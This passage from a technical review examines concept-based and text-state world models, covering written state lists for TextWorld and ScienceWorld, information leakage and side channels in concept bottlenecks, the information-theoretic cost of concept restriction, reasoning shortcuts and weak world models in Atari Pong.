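The evaluation includes state F1 as well as observation F1. State F1 compares the list with the true facts the simulator needs to describe the next observation, so a true fact that matters only later counts as an error. A low state F1 therefore doesn't mean that most of the list is false.

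The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Environment | Design | Observation F1, 1 step | Observation F1, 9 steps | State F1, 1 step | State F1, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | No state | 0.728 | 0.505 | – | – |
| TextWorld | Leaky list | 0.693 | 0.433 | 0.290 | 0.106 |
| TextWorld | Strict vectors | 0.678 | 0.402 | – | – |
| TextWorld | Strict list | 0.729 | 0.570 | 0.305 | 0.210 |
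| ScienceWorld | No state | 0.793 | 0.654 | – | – |
| ScienceWorld | Leaky list | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.502 | 0.218 |
| ScienceWorld | Strict vectors | 0.615 | 0.597 | – | – |
| ScienceWorld | Strict list | 0.788 | 0.775 | 0.536 | 0.418 |

At one step, using only the readable list worked about as well as reading the full history. At nine steps, using only the list worked better, clearly in ScienceWorld and more modestly in TextWorld. The pattern was the same for a model with 32 billion parameters. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gained almost nothing in TextWorld, where it scored 0.401 at nine steps with a state and 0.397 without one.

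The paper's headline improvement of 98% in rollouts is the rise in state F1 on TextWorld from 0.106 with the leaky design to 0.210. The accuracy of the predicted observations improved by 32% over the leaky design and by 13% over the model with no state.

The second proposition shows that a leaky model's state can be empty, but in practice the states were far from it. At one step, the leaky lists scored only slightly below the strict ones, though the difference was larger for observations that depend on many facts. On TextWorld observations that needed at least four facts, the largest leaky model had nearly the same observation F1 as the largest strict model (0.693 versus 0.706) but a lower state F1 (0.425 versus 0.531). This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can predict observations about as well as another while having a worse state. The strict model also matched the length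 of its lists more closely to the number of facts required.

In one example, the player has spent many turns in a bathroom, then walks east into a corridor and looks around. The leaky model's list still puts the player in the bathroom, and the model predicts another description of the bathroom. The strict model's list puts the player in the corridor, and the model predicts a description of the corridor, although it also lists a cookbook as fried.

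The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of mediation. The model without a state learned to imitate the text of observations, whereas the strict model trained directly on observation F1, the measure used to test it. On ScienceWorld observations that needed at least 30 facts, the 4-billion-parameter strict model scored 0.728 at one step, and the model without a state, which had the full history, scored 0.562. Everything in the strict model's list came from that same history, so mediation alone shouldn't give it an advantage. The advantage must come from how it learned to use the information, which the difference in training could explain. Gao and colleagues describe the leaky model's training only as standard GRPO. If it lacked the support reward, which made a large difference in the ablation, part of its deficit would also come from its training.

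### Without a fixed vocabulary

In the main tests, the lists could use only predicates that match the simulator's own. The cooking prompt defines 38 of them, including "north of" and "needs cooking". This restriction makes the lists easy to score, but somebody has already decided which concepts matter, as in most of the systems described so far. The parser used for the rewards also depends on the simulator's phrasing.

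Wang and colleagues removed the fixed vocabulary, so their model chooses its own short labels and can record things that no observation states directly, such as a trend in a company's sales. They also changed the transition. In their preferred version, the model reads the starting state and the whole sequence of planned actions, then writes only the changes that each action causes. Ordinary code applies these edits. If no edit mentions a door, for example, the code copies the door's status forward, so the model can't lose it, as it could if it rewrote the whole list.

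The table gives fact F1 for ScienceWorld and the accuracy of four business figures for CEO-Bench, both out of 100:

| Design | ScienceWorld, 1 step | ScienceWorld, 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | CEO-Bench, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, one step at a time | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| History, straight to the last step | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| Written state, one step at a time | 93.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 72.2 |
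| Written state, list of edits | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 |

Written states clearly helped over ten steps in ScienceWorld, even with free labels. In CEO-Bench, a written state that the model rewrote at every step was barely better than the history, and most of the gain came from having the model edit the state instead. When tested with the invented weekly loss, the edit model lost 1.7 points on average, compared with 11.1 for the model that rewrote the state at every step. Part of this difference is due to extra rewards in training, since the edit model lost 5.4 points before it received them.

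A model can score well here and still ignore the actions. Wang and colleagues gave their models one company's history followed by three business plans. Only the fully trained edit model reliably changed its predictions in the right direction, while the same design trained with fewer rewards did not. Even the full model could be far off. It predicted that an aggressive growth plan would reduce the company's cash from $811,000 to $595,000 in ten weeks, but cash fell to $250,000. Its predictions were within $2,000 for the other two plans, under which cash hardly changed.

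### Lost facts and untested planning

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a rollout can never recover a fact the encoder misses. In the real environment, the encoder rereads the whole history at the next step and may include the fact then. Because histories grow, Gao and colleagues propose future work on encoders that update the list step by step, but this would make an omission permanent.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, studied a policy with no transition model that plays TextWorld cooking games from a written state of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). At each step, a language model rewrites this state from the previous version and the new observation. When the state contained the right facts, the agent won nearly every game, so the space was sufficient. With states written by a prompted language model, it won at most 17% of games because the model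 filled the space with the wrong information.

Training the writer raised the success rate by 7 percentage points when the agent needed the facts soon, but gave no reliable gain over longer delays. Shen and Li attribute this to credit assignment, since keeping a fact now helps only if every later rewrite also keeps it. The ablation reward has a similar problem because it scores each fact by a single step.

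A list of definite facts also represents uncertainty poorly. The encoder is instructed to include only what it can confidently infer, so if a cupboard might contain the key, the list leaves that possibility out. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of four cabinets and the agent finds the first one empty, the probability for each of the others rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Language-model agents that could query these probabilities performed better on household and science tasks, including ScienceWorld.

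That result makes it plausible that a readable state can help an agent decide what to do, but Kumar and colleagues wrote the rules for updating the probabilities by hand. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues let an agent plan with a learned list, so it is unknown whether such lists are accurate enough to improve an agent's choices.

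## What restricting a model to concepts costs in accuracy

Few of the systems described so far come with a comparison to the same model without the concept restriction. Balloch, for example, gives no scores for DreamerV3. But part of the accuracy loss follows from the concept list alone. If the list omits something relevant, training cannot raise the model's accuracy above a certain limit.

### The minimum cost

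Suppose a model assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Its log loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the one that occurs. Let h be the history, a the action, c the current concept values and o′ the next observation.

With the whole history, the best possible prediction is the true distribution p(o′ | h, a). Its average loss is the entropy H(o′ | h, a), the randomness that nobody could predict. A model that receives only c and a must make the same prediction for every history with the same concept values. The best it can do is to average the true distributions over those histories, which gives p(o′ | c, a) and a loss of H(o′ | c, a). The minimum cost of the restriction is the difference:

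H(o′ | c, a) − H(o′ | h, a) = I(o′; h | c, a)

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the history adds to what the concepts and the action already reveal about the next observation. Gao and colleagues define a state as sufficient if this quantity is zero. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) uses the counterpart for classifiers, which replaces the history with an image and the next observation with a label. A concept list is complete if the quantity is close to zero, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are seldom complete.

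The equation assumes that the model computes its concepts from the history. A simulator can also supply concept values that can't be determined from the history, such as whether a closed box contains the key. A model tested with those values could predict better than any model given only the history, but it would lose this advantage once it had to compute the concepts from the history.

A real model usually loses more accuracy than the minimum, because it predicts some concepts incorrectly, is trained on too little data, or uses a predictor that is too simple for the task.

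### A missing key

In the grid with the locked door, suppose the concept list includes "at door" and "door open" but omits "has key", and the other concepts don't indicate whether the agent has the key. The agent holds the key in half of its attempts to open the door. A model with the full history can predict with certainty whether the door will open, so its loss is zero. The concept model can do no better than predict a probability of 1/2, which gives a loss of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit per attempt. If attempts make up 5% of all steps and the omission doesn't affect predictions elsewhere, it increases the average loss by 0.05 bits per step.

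The task may depend on this, even though it looks negligible. In a rollout, the model gives the door a 50% chance of opening at each attempt, so it predicts a 97% probability that the door is open after five attempts. Picking up the key doesn't change these predictions, so training a policy inside the model doesn't reward fetching the key.

The average loss can also be large when the missing information doesn't matter. If each episode uses one of 1,024 equally likely wallpapers and no concept records which, a model that predicts images has an extra loss of 10 bits at every step. This is 200 times the loss from the missing key, although the wallpaper has no effect on the agent's reward. A model that predicts only rewards and the next concepts would not have this extra loss.

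The loss in accuracy also depends on the data. If the agent holds the key in 90% of its attempts to open the door, the loss averages 0.47 bits per attempt. If the data come from experts who always fetch the key first, the loss is zero, and the model learns that doors always open. It would predict similar data perfectly but fail when an untrained policy tried the door without a key. A low loss on expert demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a concept list is complete.

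### What a residual hides

A residual that stores one binary value could record whether the agent has the key, which would restore all the lost accuracy. But a large enough residual restores the lost accuracy for any concept list, including an empty one. It could record only whether the agent has the key and leave the rest to the concepts, or it could also duplicate "at door" and "door open" and make the concepts unnecessary. Both models would predict equally well, so the accuracy of a model with a residual is weak evidence about its concepts.

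Leakage also hides the loss of accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to targets that the concepts don't fully determine, which they consider the usual case in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottlenecks on bird photographs with progressively fewer concepts. Accuracy fell as concepts were removed, and it fell more in models that limit leakage, such as those that train the two stages independently. The leakier models had made up for some of the missing concepts with leaked information. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), other researchers added an explicit side channel because independent training with strict yes-or-no concepts reduced accuracy.

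Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage still can't fully explain the outcome, and it is less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing extra information but training the model to answer correctly when a person has set all the concepts to their true values, so that corrections still work. This compromise is reasonable for a classifier but riskier in reinforcement learning, because Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken the effect of corrections when the data change, and an agent's data change every time its policy improves.

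### From prediction to reward

The number of bits of information lost doesn't directly determine how much reward is lost. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang use a bound that relates a list of concepts to the return, but the bound is for policies that act on concepts without a transition model.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If two states have the same concept values, a policy that sees only concepts can't tell them apart. The error ε is the largest difference in Q between any two such states, over all actions. From any starting state, the best policy based on the concepts then loses at most

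2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall. With γ = 0.9, this is 200ε. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 20, which is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 10. An ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 2, a fifth of the largest possible return. In general, the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 here and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

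A concept set that omits the key fails this test by a wide margin. Suppose the agent is at the door and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, which is two steps beyond the door. With the key, opening the door has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Without the key, the attempt fails, and if fetching the key takes ten more actions, the value is 0.9¹³ = 0.25. The difference is 0.56, so the bound is at least 111. An omission that loses 0.05 bits on average produces a very large ε because ε measures the worst confusion between states, however rare it is.

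The bound can also be extremely loose. Raman and colleagues give an example with four states in a ring, where the agent can stay or move either way. It receives a reward of 1 at each step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. With γ = 0.9, an agent that only knows whether the state's number is even can act optimally, and its average return is 9.5. If it only knows whether the number is divisible by 3, it can't distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 4, and its average return falls to 9.1. For this second concept, ε is 1.9 and the bound is 380, but the agent loses at most 0.9 from any starting state.

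Concepts have to distinguish more states for a transition model than for a policy. Suppose two corridors are mirror images that lead to the goal in the same number of steps. An agent in either corridor has the same Q for every action, so ε allows one concept to cover both. But the corridors look different and lead to different rooms, so a model that predicts the next room or the next image has to distinguish them. The stricter condition, bisimulation, requires states with the same concepts to give the same rewards and lead to the same next concepts with the same probabilities.

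### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

Raman and colleagues turn the bound into a method called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which picks k concepts from a longer list of candidates:

1. They train an ordinary agent without concepts and estimate Q from its experience.
2. They record the states it visits and group those with identical values for all the candidates. In Pong, 200,000 steps with 228 candidate concepts gave only 1,951 groups.
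3. An optimiser looks for the k concepts that leave the smallest total difference in Q between groups the policy can no longer distinguish. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs that call for different actions.

A variant called DRS-log allows for mistakes in detecting the concepts. If a detector is right 95% of the time and two states truly differ in that concept, the detected values differ with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

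Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the list with the smallest possible ε, but the proof relies on a constraint that they dropped in their tests because it reduced performance. The version they tested minimises a total instead of the largest difference, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

They compared DRS with choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose values vary most, and a greedy method that picks those that best explain Q. Each method could keep a quarter of the candidates. The last column gives results after the experimenters corrected a random half of the concepts. For these tests, they deliberately undertrained the agents in every environment except CartPole:

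| Environment | Advantage of DRS over the best alternative, true concepts | Advantage after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid (key and door) | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | None | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Glucose (insulin doses for diabetes) | 44% | Not tested |

In Pong, DRS did poorly with the true concepts but well with detected ones. Its agents were already ahead before corrections, so their large advantages afterward don't mean that corrections helped DRS more. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agent's own reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

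The MiniGrid selection shows which concepts affect decisions. DRS kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which the other two informed methods left out. It also kept one concept for whether the door is open and one for the key's position. No candidate concept records whether the agent is holding the key, though the key's recorded position may indicate this.

These comparisons are between concept lists, so they don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by being restricted to concepts. The closest evidence comes from varying the length of the list. On a scale from 0 to 100, the CartPole agent never exceeded 38 with two concepts, but it reached 77 with three concepts and detectors that were 95% accurate. In MiniGrid, more accurate detectors mainly sped up training, while more concepts raised the agent's final performance. This is consistent with the information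 argument, since training longer can't replace a missing concept.

### How much a model relies on its side channel

A side channel hides how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is restricted to concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) therefore measure how much a classifier depends on its side channel. They run each trained classifier twice, first normally and then with the side channel's content replaced by a value that is the same for every image, so that only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that receive the same answer in both runs.

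Classifiers trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the side channel was unnecessary because the concepts were two handwritten digits and the label was their sum. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the two runs. With the penalty, classifiers with a neural network after the concepts predicted the sums accurately while barely using the side channel. For one classifier of celebrity faces, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalised version classified faces as young or not mainly from concepts such as grey hair, while many of the largest weights in the other version belonged to unnamed numbers.

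Classifiers with a linear stage after the concepts were very inaccurate on the sums without the side channel. The concepts contained all the information needed, but a linear stage couldn't combine them correctly. The same can happen in a transition model. If a lever opens a closed door and closes an open one, the door will be open at the next step only if exactly one of "door open" and "lever pulled" is true now, and no linear function of the two can express this. Adding concepts for everything in the room would not help a linear model unless one of them encoded this combination.

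Debot and Marra count the vectors in a concept embedding layer as part of the side channel. For CBWM, the test would therefore have to disable the residual and also fix each concept's active and inactive vectors, so that only the probabilities can vary. Balloch reports no such test.

The score can also be misleading when most steps are easy to predict. In the grid with the missing key, suppose a residual records the key and the tester disables that residual. The model might then always predict that the door stays shut, which is wrong for half of the attempts to open it, or 2.5% of all steps. The score would still be 97.5%, but a planner could no longer use the model to make a sensible plan. Comparing whole rollouts, or only the attempts to open the door, would reveal the problem.

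Measuring leakage does not replace measuring the accuracy lost by restricting a model to concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines one leakage measure as the information that a predicted concept carries about the label, minus the information that its true value carries. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this measure to several designs and reports 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for a design that predicts the label from the image instead of the concepts. The second design leaks almost nothing through its concepts because its label prediction hardly depends on them.

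### Similar accuracy from wrong concepts

A classifier can also keep its accuracy by using concepts that are absent from the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measure this with three quantities: accuracy on the main task, sparsity (the share of concepts that are switched off for an image) and precision (the share of switched-on concepts that are really present). Clarity is their harmonic mean:

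Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of the quantities is low. The table shows three of their models for identifying birds, with 312 possible concepts. Two of them detect concepts with CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text matches an image, and the third learned from concept labels:

| Source of concepts | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Share of all concept values correct | Clarity |
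|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, most accurate version | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 78.5% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, sparser version | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.2% | 87.1% | 0.38 |
| Concept labels | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 90.2% | 0.72 |

The sparser CLIP model and the model trained on labels identify birds about equally well and get a similar share of concept values right. But the CLIP model switches on about 14 concepts per image, of which only two or three are present, while the model trained on labels switches on about 11, of which roughly six are present. The share of correct values barely reflects this difference because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model that switches on few concepts still gets most values right.

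Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge, from the switched-on concepts alone, whether a model had classified an image correctly. People's average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). Judging by the reported p-values, these correlations rest on only eight models, so the small difference between them is weak evidence that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

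Precision matters for transition models too, but Clarity would be a poor overall score for them because it doesn't penalise a model for missing concepts that are present. A bird classifier can miss most of a bird's attributes and still name the species, but a transition model that misses "has key" will mispredict whether the door opens. Andreoni and colleagues evaluate CGWM with F1, which does penalise missed concepts.

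### Narrowing the gap by distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate the output probabilities of another. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, use it to make bottlenecks more accurate without a side channel. Their teacher is a linear classifier that reads the image features directly, and the student is the last stage of a concept bottleneck:

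| Images | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on objects and an eighth on scenes. It can't supply information that the concepts lack. In the grid, a teacher with access to "has key" would predict that the door opens in half of the attempts and stays shut in the other half. A student without "has key" can only imitate the average, 1/2, so its loss is still one bit. Distillation can, however, help the student make better use of its concept values, including any information that has leaked into them. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

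They also found that some concept bottleneck models have almost no accuracy gap because the concepts don't really restrict them. In several recent designs, one matrix turns image features into concept values and another turns those values into a label. Applying two matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so the classifier can work as if the concepts were not there. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", these linear models still classified more than 85% of the objects correctly.

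Adding a nonlinear layer before the concepts made the choice of concepts matter. Using random strings as concepts then reduced accuracy on objects by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 57%. Guessing would give 1%, so even meaningless concept values carried a lot of information about the image.

Random concepts would be an equally useful control for transition models. If a model predicts just as well with scrambled concept labels, its accuracy can't be credited to the concepts. Among the world models described here, Balloch's BWM comes closest to such a control, since it has the concept layer but no labels.

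### When the cost vanishes or reverses

Restricting a model to concepts need not reduce its accuracy if the concepts are complete. They are complete by design in CGWM's standard games, where the objects in each cell and the action fully determine the next state.

Restricting a model to concepts can even improve accuracy when data is limited, because the minimum loss in accuracy applies to ideal predictors, not to ones that must learn from data. With three yes-or-no concepts and six actions, the grid has only 48 combinations, and a model needs at most one example of each to learn a deterministic rule for the door. A model that starts from images must also learn which of 12,288 numbers matter. Suppose that, with little data, the image model loses 0.20 bits per step relative to the ideal, while the concept model loses only 0.07, of which 0.05 comes from the missing key and 0.02 from learning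 errors. The concept model is then more accurate. With enough data, the image model becomes more accurate because its loss approaches zero, while the concept model's falls only to 0.05.

CGWM's lead over LeWorldModel shrank as the training data grew. After 40 imagined steps in Two Rooms, CGWM's F1 was 0.41 higher with 50 training trajectories and 0.14 higher with 3,200. Both models read the first image about equally well, so LeWorldModel's errors came from predicting the dynamics. LeWorldModel solved nearly every case in the simplest version of Two Rooms but almost none that needed more than 15 actions. However, a concept model that had to learn its rules would have a smaller advantage.

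Concept labels also give a bottleneck model information that an unrestricted model usually doesn't have. Koh and colleagues' error rates on bird classification separate the effect of this information from the effect of the restriction. Learning the concepts as an extra output raised an ordinary network's accuracy by 1.3 points, and forcing the prediction through the concepts then lowered it by 3.7 points.

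Concepts with discrete values have another advantage in rollouts, since rounding can remove small errors. If a model predicts 0.97 for "door open" and rounds it to 1 before the next step, the error of 0.03 doesn't accumulate. But a prediction that rounds to the wrong value becomes entirely wrong. If this happens at 1% of steps and nothing corrects it, the chance of a mistake within 20 steps is 18%. Dreamer's unnamed discrete codes can benefit from rounding in the same way, so the advantage doesn't depend on the values having names.

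The available comparisons for transition models are uneven:

| System | Comparison | Restricted model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBWM | No scores for DreamerV3 | – | – |
| CGWM, Ice Slider puzzles solved | LeWorldModel | 100% | 69.1% |
| NeSy-MM, enemy test on familiar games | Transformer | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Gao and colleagues' written list, TextWorld, 1 step | Same language model with the full history | 0.729 | 0.728 |
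| Gao and colleagues' written list, ScienceWorld, 1 step | Same language model with the full history | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Wang and colleagues' written state, ScienceWorld, 1 step | Prediction from the history | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' written state, CEO-Bench, 1 step | Prediction from the history | 92.2 | 92.5 |

Only the comparisons with language models come close to measuring how much the restriction reduces accuracy. CGWM and NeSy-MM received rules that their competitors had to learn, so their results combine the effects of the restriction and the rules. Compared with the history, the written states lost at most about one point out of 100 at one step and usually did better over longer rollouts.

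Individual results again differ from the average. On TextWorld observations that depend on at least four facts, Gao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.614 for the 4-billion-parameter model with a list and 0.634 for the one with the full history. At 32 billion parameters, the model with the list scored higher, at 0.706 against 0.655. The smaller list model's deficit is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The larger list model's lead probably reflects the different training objectives, like the similar lead on ScienceWorld.

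None of these studies estimates the information loss itself. To do so, researchers could train one model on the history and another on only the concepts, using the same data and log loss, then subtract the history model's loss on new data from the concept model's. This estimate would be reliable only if the history model were close to ideal, because a poorly trained one would make the information loss look smaller than it is. Researchers would also need to report the estimate separately for rare but decisive steps, such as attempts to open a locked door.

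## Whether the concepts track the environment's true factors

A model can predict accurately through concepts whose names are misleading. The statement that a transition model has learned "door open" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model predicts the concept's label correctly. Testing this takes true labels for new observations and a count of how often the concept is true.
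2. The concept's representation holds nothing else. Testing this takes a measure of leakage, like the one Almudévar and colleagues used on image classifiers.
3. The model changes the concept correctly when the actions change. Testing this takes pairs of runs that start from the same state of the environment and differ only in their actions.
4. The concept corresponds to a factor that drives the environment. Testing this takes a change to that factor in the environment itself, with everything else held fixed.

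A concept can pass the first three tests and fail the last. Suppose a lamp above the door lights up whenever the agent holds the key. A model could label "lamp lit" perfectly, leak nothing, and correctly predict that picking up the key turns on the lamp. But the key is what opens the door, so if the bulb breaks, a model that relies on "lamp lit" will wrongly predict that the door stays shut for an agent with the key.

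The evidence on concept-based transition models covers these claims unevenly:

| System | Correct labels | Nothing else in the concept | Correct response to actions | Link to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBWM | 91.9% mean accuracy | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CGWM | F1 of 1.00 | The fixed rules can't use leaked information | Correct over 40 steps, and good enough for planning | People supplied the true rules |
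| Gao and colleagues' written list | State F1 between 0.21 and 0.54 | Not tested | Tested over rollouts, but not with paired actions | Vocabulary comes from the simulator |
| Wang and colleagues' list of edits | No fixed vocabulary to score | Not tested | Right direction for three business plans | Not tested |

CGWM has the strongest record, but mostly because people gave it the environment's rules.

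### What 92% accuracy can mean

CBWM's concepts mostly record whether an object is in the scene. Suppose the list has 50 objects and each scene contains 4 of them. A network that always answers "absent" is right about 46 of the 50, which is an accuracy of 92%. The same accuracy can describe much better models:

| Objects in the scene | What the model gets wrong | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
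| 4 of 50 | Misses all 4 | 92% | 0 |
| 4 of 50 | Misses 2 and reports 2 that are absent | 92% | 0.50 |
| 4 of 50 | Reports 4 that are absent | 92% | 0.67 |
| 25 of 50 | Misses 4 | 92% | 0.91 |

Interpreting the 91.9% requires knowing how often each object is present. Balloch gives the accuracy for each concept, but his chapter on CBWM reports neither these base rates nor F1. The model detected the moka pots in the intervention test, so it doesn't always predict "absent", but it is unclear how much better it does than a model that would.

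The validation images came from the same 90 tasks as the training images. If every demonstration of a task uses the same objects, the network could learn to recognise the scene and recall which objects belong there, without detecting any of them. Removing one object from a familiar scene would test this. The moka pot test doesn't show whether this happens, because it changed a value inside the model rather than the scene.

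Object presence is also a poor test of dynamics. When the robot moves a bowl to a plate, the bowl is still in the scene, so a model that copies the previous value will almost always be right. "Grasped" changes with the robot's actions, but averaging over all the concepts hides how well the model predicts it.

### Stable vectors and sufficient states

Balloch's other evidence is that CBWM's concept vectors changed little while the agent adapted to a new task. This measures how much the concepts changed during adaptation, but doesn't test whether they match the environment. If "has key" detects the corner where the key usually lies, and adaptation leaves its vector unchanged, the concept is as wrong as before. A vector that is the same for every image would also be stable, even though it carries no information about the environment.

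Gao and colleagues' sufficient states have a similar limit, since a model can swap "open" and "closed" throughout and predict equally well. Let E be the encoder, T the transition, D the decoder and π the swap. The swapped model has the encoder πE, the transition πTπ⁻¹ and the decoder Dπ⁻¹, so its prediction is

Dπ⁻¹ · πTπ⁻¹ · πE = DTE

This is the same as the original model's prediction, so no test of predicted observations can distinguish the two models, even though one of them labels every open door as closed.

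A pretrained language model is unlikely to swap two common words consistently, because pretraining strongly ties them to their usual meanings. Smaller errors are more plausible. For example, Gao and colleagues' model correctly described the corridor but listed a cookbook as fried. State F1 can detect such errors because it compares the model's list with the simulator's facts.

### Reasoning shortcuts

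When people write the transition rules, the model can no longer rename its concepts freely, because the rules refer to them by name. But the rules may still fit more than one set of meanings for the concepts, as in the earlier example where an encoder swapped "goal" and "lava". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this problem, known as reasoning shortcuts.

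Suppose a model of the grid has one rule: the door opens exactly when the agent has the key, is at the door and chooses "open". The training labels record only whether the door opened. Here are two encoders that fit:

| True situation | Intended encoder | Swapped encoder | Does "open" work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, at the door | has key, at door | has key, at door | Yes |
| Key, elsewhere | has key | at door | No |
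| No key, at the door | at door | has key | No |
| No key, elsewhere | neither | neither | No |

Both encoders obey the rule and match every label. So does any encoder that produces both concepts for the situation in the first row and any combination except both for each of the remaining three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 encoders, only one of which is intended.

The mistake becomes visible when someone uses the concepts for a new purpose. If a planner with the swapped encoder is told to make "has key" true, it walks to the door and stops there. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The car can confuse the two and still stop every time. If a new rule lets it pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, it may drive into a pedestrian it has classified as a red light.

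Adding rules can remove a shortcut. In the grid, a rule that picking up the key makes "has key" true would rule out the swap, provided the training data include pickups away from the door. Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the kind of network and the loss. Labelling the concepts is a more direct remedy, but avoiding shortcuts without expensive labelling remains an open problem. CBWM has such labels, so it is less prone to this failure, but it can still learn a correlate of a concept, such as the corner where the key lies.

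A model can also satisfy its rules trivially, which *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats as a separate kind of shortcut. CGWM's encoder could have satisfied its rules by never detecting the agent, so Andreoni and colleagues blocked some of the gradients to prevent this. They found that CGWM learned the right meanings for its concepts when the rules were complete, but they warn that weaker knowledge may bring reasoning shortcuts back.

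People can look for shortcuts before training by checking whether the rules allow more than one assignment of meanings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study a simple check that swaps two concept values in a valid assignment. If the result is still valid, there is a shortcut. But there can be a shortcut even when no such swap is valid. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, swapping any two of the three names breaks the rules about what beats what, but rotating all three leaves the rules intact.

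Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. When their algorithm finds alternative meanings, it adds constraints until only the intended one remains.

Shortcuts cause problems beyond planning. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) points out that they undermine debugging and interventions, because nobody knows what an affected concept means.

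### Strong agents with weak world models in Pong

A model can also represent the right factor but predict its changes incorrectly. In the Atari game Pong, the ball and the two paddles determine almost everything that happens. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* tested two ordinary world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Pong and Breakout. Linear probes could read object positions from both models' internal features. Shifting the features along the probes' directions changed the predictions accordingly, so the models were using this information.

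DIAMOND was also one of five world models that Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. None of the five has a concept bottleneck. Lu and colleagues trained each agent in the usual way, froze its world model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside the frozen model. They then tested the new policy in the real game, where returns range from −21 to 21:

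| World model | Return of the original agent | Return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern holds well beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policy did worse than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. (DIAMOND was too expensive to test on all of them.)

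To see what went wrong, Lu and colleagues let a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside each frozen model. The ball vanished in DreamerV3, the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND, the ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus, and STORM did not respond properly to actions. The rollouts looked consistent when the original agents played inside their own models, so a researcher who watched only those would have missed the problem.

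One explanation is that the model only has to be accurate near the situations its agent currently visits, because new experience keeps correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing each world model partway through training while the agent continued learning. DreamerV3's final return fell from 1.0 to −19.0 or lower, and DIAMOND's also fell, but Simulus did no worse. Constant correction seems to be part of the explanation but not all of it.

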